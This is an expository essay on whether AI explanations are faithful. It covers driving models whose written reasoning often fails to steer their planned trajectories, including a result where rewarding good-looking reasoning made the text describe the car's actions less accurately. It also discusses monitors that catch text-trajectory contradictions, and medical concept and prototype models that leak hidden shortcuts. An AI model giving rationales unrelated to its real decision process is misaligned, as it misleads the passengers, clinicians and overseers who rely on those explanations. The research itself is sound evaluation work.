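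## Explanations of driving systems and their effect on people in the car

A passenger in an automated car rarely has time to check an explanation, whereas a clinician who doubts one can look at the X-ray again. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia's account of a driving model that writes a short rationale before each plan, reports that the model takes 70 milliseconds to write 40 tokens, or roughly 30 words. At four words a second, a person would need more than seven seconds to read them, and a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 100 metres in that time.

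Explanations of driving mostly serve people who read them later. Engineers use them before a release, and investigators after a crash. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) also lists insurance companies and passengers, but a passenger can do little with an explanation except form a general opinion of the car.

Many of a driving system's outputs are classifications. One component labels objects as pedestrians or vehicles, another marks which parts of the road are free, and a third chooses a manoeuvre such as braking or changing lane. Some developers replace this chain with a single network. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes one that takes in pixels and outputs a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. An explanation of a trajectory can be faithful or unfaithful in the same way as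 an explanation of a classification, although a trajectory is a set of numbers rather than a category. Explanations matter more for a single network because it produces no intermediate labels that an investigator could check after a crash, such as whether a pedestrian detector found the pedestrian.

### Highlighted pixels and the steering angle

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, made heat maps for an early version of PilotNet that controlled only the steering. Their method averages the feature maps in each convolutional layer, enlarges the top average to the size of the one below, multiplies the two, and repeats this down to the image. The maps marked lane lines, the bases of cars and, on one road, the grass at the edge. But the calculation never uses the steering angle, so by itself it shows where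 the network's filters respond, which may not be what determines the steering.

The team therefore tested the maps on 200 images. They took the brightest regions of each map, widened them by 30 pixels, and slid those parts of the image sideways while the rest stayed in place. The steering changed almost as much as when they slid the whole image. Sliding only the rest of the image had a much smaller effect.

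Shifting pixels suits driving better than blacking them out, because a lane line slightly further left is ordinary and calls for a predictable change in steering. The test is still lenient, because widening the marked areas by 30 pixels turns a thin lane line into a band about 60 pixels across. The result is therefore better evidence that the network uses the area around the marked objects than that it uses the exact pixels. The team also didn't test a rival map, such as one from an edge detector, which would mark lane lines and car bodies too and might have passed. The published changes are medians, which would hide a minority of images on which the network steered by something else.

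Kim and Canny studied a driving controller with built-in attention. Their network divides each frame into 10 by 20 cells and multiplies each cell's features by an attention weight before it computes the steering. They grouped the highlighted areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time, and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. On the two datasets for which they give figures, 62% and 58% of the blobs were spurious. For example, the network attended to trees and bushes where road signs often stand. Kim and Canny's explanation is that attention has to pass on everything that might matter, and later layers decide what does. So attention weights can mostly highlight areas that don't affect the steering, even though the network uses those weights to compute it.

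The true share of spurious blobs could be lower, because blacking out one blob at a time misses redundant cues, such as a pair of lane lines. If the filter looks for a loss of accuracy, as the method section describes, it would also remove the blobs an engineer would most want to see. These are shortcuts that make the steering worse, and the filter would drop them from the map because blacking them out improves the steering.

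Attention doesn't always give readable maps either. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding ordinary visual attention to the driving network ChauffeurNet gave vague maps that did not make the network more interpretable.

### Causal confusion

Driving networks often learn by imitating recordings of human drivers. These recordings contain traces of the driver's own actions, which a network can use as a shortcut that was not available to the hospital-marker classifier. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera whose view includes both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on this footage learns to brake when the light is on.

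Suppose the driver brakes for five seconds, the camera records ten frames a second, and the light shows up one frame late. The rule "brake if the light is on" is right on 49 of the 50 braking frames. It fails only on the first frame, the only one where somebody had to notice the pedestrian. Once the network is driving, nobody else presses the brake, so the light stays off and the car never starts to brake.

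The same thing happens without a dashboard light. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and others, who trained a network to drive in a realistic video game, with and without a record of the car's recent path. The version with the record predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it drove worse, averaging 6.49 collisions against 3.38 and 2.94 interventions against 1.30. These counts varied a lot between runs, but de Haan and colleagues cite two other groups who also found that adding history made driving worse. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls a widespread form of this failure, in which the network repeats its previous action, the copycat problem.

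A heat map might show that the network relies on the dashboard light, which is in the image, but it can't show reliance on a list of past speeds and positions, which isn't. Accuracy on recorded driving can't reveal that reliance either, since the shortcut improves the score, but letting the network drive can. De Haan and colleagues propose training one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then finding the inputs that matter by letting it drive with different subsets or by asking an expert what to do in disputed situations.

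*GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people look to guide the network's training. This may well reduce the confusion. It will presumably also produce heat maps that match human expectations, so a reviewer should give those maps less weight than maps from a network trained without gaze data.

### Reasons tied to the controller

Written explanations could in principle include things a heat map can't show, such as past speeds. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim and colleagues distinguish rationalisations, which justify the car's behaviour after the fact, from introspective explanations, which draw on the controller's internal state. They built an introspective system by aligning the text-writing model's attention with the controller's, so that both attend to the same parts of the scene. They trained it on 6,984 video clips with descriptions such as "The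 car slows down" and reasons such as "because it is about to merge with the busy highway".

Alignment ties the text to a place in the image, but not to what the controller detected there. If Kim and Canny's figures also apply here, more than half of the attended places may not affect the steering. The main evidence that alignment helped is Kim and colleagues' report that it generally produced explanations that better matched "human rationalizations of the driving videos". The people who supplied those rationalizations had watched the videos but knew nothing about the controller, so the match measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

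### Planners that ignore their own reasoning

Newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, write their reasoning before producing a trajectory, so the reasoning can at least influence the plan. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does. They built about 50,000 training examples from real drives and had GPT-4.1 write the reasoning. They showed GPT-4.1 the path that the human driver went on to take and had it explain that path, so the training text was itself a rationalisation.

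They then trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different inputs, and also altered the inputs of a trained version. The scores come from simulated driving over three seconds, and higher is better.

| Version of the model | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Writes reasoning, then plans | 92.4 |
| Plans without writing reasoning | 92.6 |
| Plans without reasoning or camera images | 92.5 |
| Writes reasoning, but about images from a contradictory scene | 92.3 |
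| Writes reasoning, but with an incompatible decision swapped in | 92.2 |
| Writes reasoning, but gets no speed, past path or route | 79.2 |

The version without visual input drove as well as the one with visual input and reasoning. Song and colleagues conclude that the models plan from their speed, past path and route, and that the reasoning is a by-product. This is another case of causal confusion, in which the models also produce fluent reasoning.

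A blind car's success also reflects how it was tested. Over three seconds, most cars carry on roughly as before, and the simulated traffic didn't react to the car. The scores therefore don't rule out that reasoning would help in harder situations.

In the first of two more direct experiments, the team mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, but didn't change the images. In every sample they inspected, the model's reasoning still fit the scene, for example by supporting a left turn, but its planned path went in the direction of the false history. In the second, they added a false sideways velocity equal to 10% of the car's speed. This moved the planned endpoint by 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as the false velocity would have carried the car. GPT-4o, a much larger model that they hadn't trained for driving,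 also followed the false input, but its endpoint moved less (2.55 metres).

### Rewarding agreement between text and trajectory

Nvidia tried to train the gap away. Its labelling rules for Alpamayo-R1 allow a reason to cite only what was visible in the two seconds before the decision, which stops the text from appealing to later events. After imitation training, Nvidia added rewards. A larger model graded the reasoning from 0 to 5 against a reference text. A separate program converted the trajectory into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and gave a point if the text described the same behaviour both in speed and in direction. These results are for a small, 0.5-billion-parameter version:

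| Training | Reasoning grade | Agreement of text and trajectory | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Rewards for reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

In the second row, rewarding good-looking reasoning improved the text by 45% by the grader's standard but made it a less accurate description of what the car was about to do. This is the result to worry about, because a developer who measured only the quality of the text would have seen only the improvement.

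The agreement reward fixed this, but agreement is weaker than faithfulness. The program checks only the manoeuvre, not the reason, so "slow down for the pedestrian" and "slow down for the red light" earn the same point if the car slows down. A model could also earn the point by writing text to match a trajectory it would have chosen anyway.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) builds its training labels from a rule-based planner, using the planner's trajectories and deriving the reasoning from its record of active constraints and safety checks. These labels are faithful to the planner, but the network that learns to imitate them is a different model and could learn the text and the trajectory separately.

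### Editing the text, the scene and the sensors

Outside researchers have since tested the released Alpamayo models. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four driving models and measured how far the planned trajectory moved. They subtracted the movement caused by paraphrasing the reasoning, to discount sensitivity to wording. They also blanked the cameras and measured the resulting movement for comparison. The distances are averages in metres, and ORION's come from a different dataset from the other three models'.

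| Model | Reasoning deleted | Stated decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Car ends up on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 | too few cases |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.64 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |

For AutoVLA, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning, yet the text usually named the right direction. In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, rewriting the stated decision moved the trajectory a fifth as much as blanking the cameras, the largest such effect of the four, but the car went to the stated side slightly less often than chance. Text can therefore describe a plan well without influencing it, or the reverse.

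The coin-toss result probably understates how often the stated side matches the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues compared the stated side with the sideways position of the trajectory's endpoint, but a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) point out this problem with raw coordinates in *Drive the Thoughts*. They judged 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5 by hand, first setting aside 50 whose reasoning was unreliable, mostly because it misdescribed the scene. The trajectory matched the text in 74 of the other 100.

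Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that a model had cited, such as a stopped truck, from the camera frames and reran three of the models. The new reasoning never described the erased object as still present, but the trajectory didn't always follow the new reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, 2026) replaced the reasoning of ORION and the Alpamayo models while they drove in a simulator. ORION reacted to the text but not to its meaning, although it had looked the most faithful before the replacements. When its own text called for acceleration at low speed, the planned action agreed 96.5% of the time. Inserting text from a moment when ORION had braked shortened the planned distance in 81.9% of steps. The same words in random order did so in 81.4%,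 and repeating the single word "depicts" did so in 90.4%, with nearly twice the effect.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. When the text described an imaginary car ahead, the model planned to brake, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20.1 metres less than it otherwise would have. The simulator's images were unlike the model's training data, which probably weakened its vision, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of the effect as an upper limit. The text's influence also depended on how conspicuous a real obstacle was.

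Faithfulness carries a risk, because a car that acts on its reasoning also acts on the errors in it. Yu and colleagues found the reasoning about lane changes reliable in only 16 of 42 cases, compared with 40 of 52 for following another vehicle. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) cites a lower overall figure, with fewer than half of a driving model's rationales matching the scene. It proposes a control that adjusts how strongly the text influences the trajectory, and reports that this improves driving. Weakening that influence may be safer for passengers, even though it makes the text a poorer explanation of the car's driving.

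Better training hasn't clearly made the explanations more accurate. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a hand comparison of 200 of the model's explanations from before and after reinforcement learning, the stage in which Nvidia applies its rewards. Yu and colleagues summarise a human evaluation of this kind by Foutter and others, in which the trajectories often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Testing models on questions doesn't establish whether their explanations are accurate either. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if something changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and models that answered well were not reliably better at predicting trajectories.

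### Explanations that software can read in time

A program can check the reasoning before the car acts on it, which no person can do. Among the 100 reliable cases that Yu and colleagues judged, 7 of the 26 trajectories that contradicted their text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched it. They built monitors to detect these contradictions. Describing the trajectory relative to the lane, instead of giving only raw coordinates, raised the monitors' accuracy from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82 on a measure that combines missed contradictions and false alarms. False alarms were still common. The benchmark is small, and one person labelled most of it.

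*Lost in Fog* (2026) tests a different alarm by disturbing the sensor input of Alpamayo-R1 in eight ways and checking whether the explanation changes. The trajectory moved by 21.8 metres on average when the explanation changed, and by 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. A severe disturbance could have changed both separately, so this isn't evidence that the explanation controls the trajectory. The text can still warn of an error without describing how the model works, like the highlighted punctuation that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. On the road, however, a monitor has no undisturbed copy of the scene for comparison.

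### What explanations do to passengers

Passengers can't see the controller, but they can see the road, so they notice when an explanation is false. Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, had 232 people take simulated rides in which the explanations were accurate or contained errors. The driving was identical. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) gives the average scores, on scales from 1 to 10:

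| | Accurate explanations | Low level of error | High level of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Preference for relying on the car | 3.65 | 2.43 | 1.60 |

The second row shows a yes-or-no choice on a rescaled range. If 1 means nobody and 10 means everybody, about 29% of people preferred to rely on the car when its explanations were accurate, and about 7% did when the explanations had the most errors.

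Kaufman and Kirsh call it surprising that errors in the explanations lowered ratings of the driving itself. The lower ratings make sense if the explanations are faithful, since a car that reports a pedestrian who isn't there may soon brake for one. If a separate model writes the text, an error in it may be unrelated to the driving. The participants could not tell which kind of explanation they were hearing. By the same logic, a manufacturer could raise confidence in a car by improving the commentary without changing the driving.

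Vaguer explanations can also make a driving system's errors less visible. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), Omeiza and colleagues at Oxford compared abstract explanations with specific ones. A specific explanation can reveal that the car has mistaken a van for a bus, while a vague one about traffic ahead would be true either way. Specificity had no significant effect on how safe passengers felt. Their wish to take control did differ between the two types of explanation in the condition labelled 50, apparently the one with more perception errors. Presumably the specific explanations exposed errors that the abstract ones hid. Mistaking a van for a bus is usually harmless, and hiding it could stop a passenger from grabbing the wheel and causing a crash, but vague explanations would also hide dangerous errors, such as mistaking a cyclist for a signpost.

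*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) collected human-written explanations of cars' behaviour in short videos, and concluded that people are likely to be more satisfied by explanations of a car's goals and beliefs than by explanations of how it works. The ratings did not depend on whether a person or a computer was supposed to be driving. Passengers are therefore likely to be satisfied by an explanation such as "It wanted to let the cyclist pass", even when the car was only continuing its previous braking.

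### Passengers compared with clinicians

The passenger studies introduced a different kind of error from the clinical ones. Kayser and colleagues gave clinicians wrong advice, and mostly true text made them more likely to accept it. Kaufman and Kirsh kept the driving the same but made the explanations wrong, and passengers trusted the car less. These results are compatible because passengers could compare the explanation with a street they could see and understand, whereas a misleading description of an X-ray can be accurate but incomplete.

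The outcomes also differ, because clinicians in most of those experiments gave a diagnosis that researchers could mark right or wrong, while the passengers mainly reported comfort, confidence and a wish for control. Those reports can't show whether passengers relied on the car too much. The passengers were also not professionals, and nobody in a simulated ride could be hurt. On a real road passengers themselves can be hurt, and a passenger who sleeps or reads because the car explains itself well has in effect accepted in advance everything the car decides.

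The most important case for approval is a car that drives badly but explains itself convincingly, and neither passenger study was designed to test it. An experiment could use a planner like the one Song and colleagues tested, which describes the scene correctly but then follows a false history. It could measure how soon passengers in a simulator take over with the planner's commentary on and off. If they take over later with the commentary on, the explanations have made the car more dangerous, even if the passengers liked them.

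## Approval without post-hoc explanations: self-explaining models and outcome testing

If a convincing explanation can make an unsound classifier look sound, an approver might do better to refuse post-hoc explanations. The approver could then either require a self-explaining model, which computes its output through steps that people can read, or judge the classifier only by its measured results.

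### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, users can't tell which 10% it gets wrong. Rudin also shows heat maps for a photograph of a husky in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the evidence for "transverse flute".

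Rudin calls the usual objection to readable models, that they are less accurate, a myth. She cites COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict rearrest. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about a defendant. The long questionnaire also makes mistakes more likely. If staff mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of questionnaires (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one error.

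These examples use tables of meaningful facts, but an X-ray is a grid of pixels. Rudin accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images, but maintains that developers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) partly disagree. In *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, they write that transparent models such as decision trees often lack the capacity that imaging needs.

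Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require developers to report how accurate interpretable methods are. Both rules depend on the test data. In an earlier example, a pneumonia model was right 93% of the time with the hospital marker and 80% with the lungs alone. On data from the same hospitals, a black box that used the marker would beat an interpretable model that used only the lungs by 13 points, so the stricter rule would allow its deployment.

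### How a concept bottleneck reaches a diagnosis

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier made of two networks. The first scores the image on concepts that people have chosen, such as "bone spur" or "narrowed joint space". The second, smaller network computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. A radiologist who disagrees with a score can replace it and see whether the diagnosis changes.

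On 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, this design was no less accurate than an ordinary network. Its typical error on a four-step scale of arthritis severity was 0.42, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary network. Replacing two of the concept scores with radiologists' values lowered the error to about 0.3.

The design can also make some shortcuts less useful. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species had one type of background in training and another in testing. The bottleneck model misidentified 48% of the birds, and an ordinary network misidentified 63%. The same wing colour occurs in many species, and therefore on many backgrounds, so the background is a poor predictor of wing colour.

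This kind of model would offer less protection on the pneumonia data. If pneumonia is far more common at one hospital, opacities probably are too, so the first network could learn to score "opacity" partly from the marker. The shortcut would then enter one step earlier, when the network scores the concepts, and the list of concepts wouldn't show it. Koh and colleagues warn that such a model can still achieve high concept accuracy on skewed data.

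### Concept scores that carry hidden information

A concept score can be accurate and still contain information about something else, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the hospital-marker classifier has a single concept, opacity. The screen shows "present" for any score above 0.5, but the second network reports pneumonia only above 0.9.

| X-ray | Opacity score | What the screen shows | Diagnosis |
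|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity, marker | 0.95 | Opacity present | Pneumonia |
| Opacity, no marker | 0.80 | Opacity present | No pneumonia |
| Clear lungs, marker | 0.20 | Opacity absent | No pneumonia |
| Clear lungs, no marker | 0.05 | Opacity absent | No pneumonia |

The concept is correct on all four X-rays. Two of them differ only in the marker but receive opposite diagnoses. "Pneumonia, because an opacity is present" sounds reasonable, and so does the negative diagnosis in the next row, since fluid or a collapsed lung can also cause an opacity.

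Developers can encourage leakage by training both networks together, with the combined loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{diagnosis}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concepts}}$$

When λ is small, a score that helps the diagnosis pays off even if it strays from the concept.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021) looked for leakage on the knee X-rays by building models with one concept each. A radiologist's grade for a single concept predicted severity with an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50 using only their own score for that concept. The scores therefore contained more information than the radiologists' grades. Some of this extra information may be harmless, because a continuous score can record the size of a bone spur more finely than a grade.

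Training the two networks separately reduces the incentive for leakage but doesn't prevent it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) took a set of handwritten digits that contained no fours or fives and trained a network to score "is a four" and "is a five". A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those scores. With neither concept present in any image, it should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The scores still helped because they reflect how much a digit looks like a four or a five, which differs between digits.

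Rounding every score to yes or no would close the leak in the table, but the first network could still use the marker to detect opacities. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a surprising amount about an image.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing how much the learned score $\hat c$ and the true concept $c$ reveal about the label $y$:

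$$\mathrm{CTL} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c, y) - I(c, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. If the four kinds of X-ray in the table are equally common and the diagnoses match the labels, the opacity score removes all the uncertainty and the true concept removes 38% of it, so the leakage score is 0.62.

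Their simpler check replaces the predicted concept scores with the true values. In one comparison on artificial data, two models had about 99% accuracy on both the concepts and the final task. Given the true concepts, one kept its accuracy, and the other was 30 percentage points less accurate than a final stage trained on true concepts. A fall like this shows that the model relied on leaked information. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model may still have leakage even if its accuracy doesn't fall.

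Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that some leakage is benign. Real lists of concepts are rarely complete, so a model restricted to them loses accuracy. Even a model without leakage can't fully explain a diagnosis that depends on something missing from the list. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes letting information leak but training the model to give the right answer when a person supplies all the concepts.

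This is a reasonable defence of accuracy, but an approver also needs to know what has leaked. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy and stores signs of metastasis in its score for tumour grade. A clinician who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's evidence about metastasis. Espinosa Zarlenga calls worries about leaked shortcuts legitimate but sets them aside as a problem for neural networks generally, although that is the problem that matters for the hospital-marker classifier.

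### How a prototype network reaches an output

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known version, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*. In an example from *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the network's explanation for classifying a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow is that the bird's head and wing bars look like those of a known clay-coloured sparrow.

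A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of cells, each described by a list of numbers. ProtoPNet measures the distance $d$ from every cell to every stored prototype, which is a list of the same length, and converts it into a similarity:

$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, a distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7 and a distance of 0.1 gives 2.4. For each prototype the network keeps only the best match anywhere in the image. It then multiplies each match by a weight and adds the results to get a score for each category. Near the end of training, the software replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training image of the right category, so that users have a picture to look at.

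The sum is faithful in a narrow sense, because those similarities and weights produce the score. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which proposes a self-explaining classifier for chest X-rays, describes a related design, PIP-Net, that makes the sum even simpler by allowing prototypes only to add evidence for a category. But neither design controls what makes two patches similar to the network.

### Matches that people would not recognise

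Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that ProtoPNet's measure of similarity can differ from a person's judgment. By adding noise too faint to see, they made the network match a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach, while it still identified the species correctly. Someone has to construct such noise deliberately, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use.

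Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment is much closer to the hospital marker. They heavily compressed the training photographs for 100 of 200 bird species, leaving faint artefacts that people barely notice. Developers could produce the same pattern by collecting images from different sources. When they showed the network an uncompressed photograph of one of the affected species, its similarity scores dropped sharply. Accuracy also fell, so the artefacts had influenced the classification. Yet the explanation still showed one bird's head beside another, without any indication of compression.

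In the pooled pneumonia data, 91% of the cases came from Mount Sinai, so most pneumonia prototypes would probably be patches from that hospital's X-rays. A radiologist shown a patient's hazy lung next to one from the training data would see two opacities, but the network might be matching the grain of the scanner. Hoffmann and colleagues report that training on varied or deliberately disturbed images made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy somewhat.

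Prototypes can also represent the wrong part of the image. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) describes a run in which PIP-Net used 48 prototypes to classify mammograms, and only 16 of the prototypes represented abnormalities that experts had marked. A reader can, however, see this kind of failure by looking through the prototypes.

### CoPA's test of altered concepts

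In *CoPA*, Dong, Lin and Yang (2025) built a concept model that diagnoses melanoma from magnified photographs of skin, using seven features that dermatologists look for. They tested its faithfulness by changing the concept scores and recording the accuracy of the diagnosis, which was 86.0% without changes.

| Change to the concept scores | One concept | Two concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a wrong concept | 86.5% | 87.1% |
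| Falsify a right concept | 83.6% | 82.8% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the model relies heavily on its concepts and that its explanations are faithful. All four changes go in the expected direction, but the test set had about 124 images (15% of 827), so each image accounts for about 0.8 percentage points. Correcting one concept led the model to classify less than one more image correctly on average, and falsifying two led it to misclassify about four more.

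CoPA's equations already make the diagnosis depend on the concept scores, so the open question is whether those scores measure the concepts they are named after. The corrections give a slight reason for doubt. CoPA was right about 77% of the concepts, an average of 1.6 wrong concepts per image. Correcting up to two should therefore have repaired most of the explanations, yet 13% of the diagnoses stayed wrong. Either an incomplete list of concepts or leakage could explain that. It would be more informative to supply all seven true values and compare the result with a final stage trained on true values, as Parisini and colleagues do.

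### SMILE's comparison with post-hoc methods

*SMILE* (Yang, Schmatz and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that selects its evidence before it makes a diagnosis. For COVID-19 patients, it divides a sheet of CT images into 100 patches and passes 30 of them to the classifier, along with 20 of 81 clinical measurements. The model predicted severe illness with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for the best earlier model in the comparison. This result supports Rudin's view that a self-explaining design need not reduce accuracy.

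Yang and colleagues then compared SMILE's chosen patches with explanations from LIME and SHAP. They measured how far confidence fell when only the marked patches remained and how much a tiny change to the image could change the explanation, with lower values being better on both measures.

| | LIME | SHAP | SMILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in confidence, CT scans (points) | 36.4 | 48.1 | 30.2 |
| Fall in confidence, eye images (points) | 12.0 | 15.1 | 9.2 |
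| Largest change in explanation, CT scans | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Largest change in explanation, eye images | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

SMILE did best throughout, but LIME and SHAP were applied to a different model, which had the same image encoders but no selection step. SMILE was trained on selected patches, while the other model was presumably trained on complete images, so part of SMILE's advantage may come from having been trained with missing patches. The comparison shows that the SMILE system as a whole does better on this test, but it doesn't isolate the faithfulness of the explanations.

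The 30-point fall is also puzzling, because if SMILE uses only the patches it selects, keeping only those patches should leave its confidence unchanged. The selection may be soft, so the other patches still contribute a little, or SMILE may select again from the reduced image. Until somebody finds out which, an approver shouldn't assume that the marked patches are all the evidence SMILE used.

Even with a strict selection, the selecting network sees the whole image, so its choice of patches could pass on extra information, much as the pattern of highlighted words revealed the outcome in the film reviews that Jacovi and Goldberg examined. A selected patch also shows only where the evidence is. Yang and colleagues applied SMILE to brain scans and caution that the regions it selected, which overlapped substantially between depressed and healthy people, are not markers of the disease.

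### The argument for approval on outcomes

Other researchers would let developers use black-box classifiers but require more rigorous testing. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), compares opaque classifiers with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Doctors accept such drugs because they work in trials. London adds that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment with a convincing rationale can still harm patients. On this view, demanding an explanation from a classifier holds it to a higher standard than doctors apply to drugs, and that standard is less reliable than testing in trials.

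Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, argue that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient, because a person reading a heat map still has to guess what the model found in the marked area. They recommend thorough validation, including on data from other places. Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, warn that a post-hoc explanation gives users a false sense of understanding, and want regulators to concentrate on whether a system is safe and effective when its intended users operate it.

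Afroogh and colleagues, who also favour certified performance, define trust as psychological confidence and reliance as practical dependence on consistent, checkable results. In their view, reliance doesn't require knowing how the system works.

The comparison with drugs is a good argument for trials but a weaker one for test-set scores. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, whereas a classifier that relies on a marker in effect works differently where the markers differ. A drug trial also measures patient outcomes, while a test set measures agreement with labels, often on images from the same hospitals that supplied the training data, and can contain all the same shortcuts. The pneumonia network achieved its AUC of 0.931 on this kind of test set.

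Trials can also miss rare failures. If a classifier makes a dangerous error in one patient in 1,000, a trial with 500 patients has a 39% chance of including at least one such error. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 patients, and someone then has to recognise the error.

A further reply is that outcome tests can show that a classifier fails without showing why. Borra and colleagues value explanations because they can help physicians notice that a model depends on artefacts or on one institution's habits. Most critics of explanations accept some version of this. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam see a use for explanations in development and auditing, and Afroogh and colleagues see one in debugging. A heat map can then prompt a test, and the approval file can include the test result rather than the map.

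### What each outcome test would catch

Suppose we test the hospital-marker classifier on 1,000 patients from a hospital that uses the marker and 1,000 from one that doesn't. The pneumonia rates are close to those at Mount Sinai and NIH, but the classifier's results are invented.

| | Hospital with marker | Hospital without marker | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detected | 323 of 340 (95%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 326 of 352 (93%) |
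| False alarms | 198 of 660 (30%) | 10 of 988 (1%) | 208 of 1,648 (13%) |

**Subgroup results.** The combined column looks good, but the separate columns show that the classifier over-diagnoses at one hospital and misses most of the pneumonia at the other. This check needs no new data, only a record of where each X-ray came from. But it depends on choosing the right groups, and a split by age or sex might not reveal these errors. Small groups also give uncertain estimates. With only 12 cases, a measured detection rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 57%, so the test would need many more patients with pneumonia from the hospital without markers.

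**External validation.** A test at a third hospital would probably reveal a fall in performance, as the Indiana X-rays did for Zech and colleagues. It wouldn't identify the marker as the cause, since a change of scanner can also lower performance. Borra and colleagues cite research on 5,478 prostate MRI studies from 13 European centres, where the AUC fell by an average of 0.05 when models were tested on scans made with another manufacturer's scanner or another protocol. External validation could also miss the fault if the outside data again came from one hospital with markers and many sick patients and another with neither.

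**Stress tests.** Erasing or adding the marker in otherwise unchanged X-rays, as in the earlier example, can identify the cause, but only if somebody already suspects the marker. The same approach works for shortcuts that nobody can see. For example, saving each image at several levels of compression would have exposed the fault in Hoffmann and colleagues' bird classifier, although its explanations showed no sign of it.

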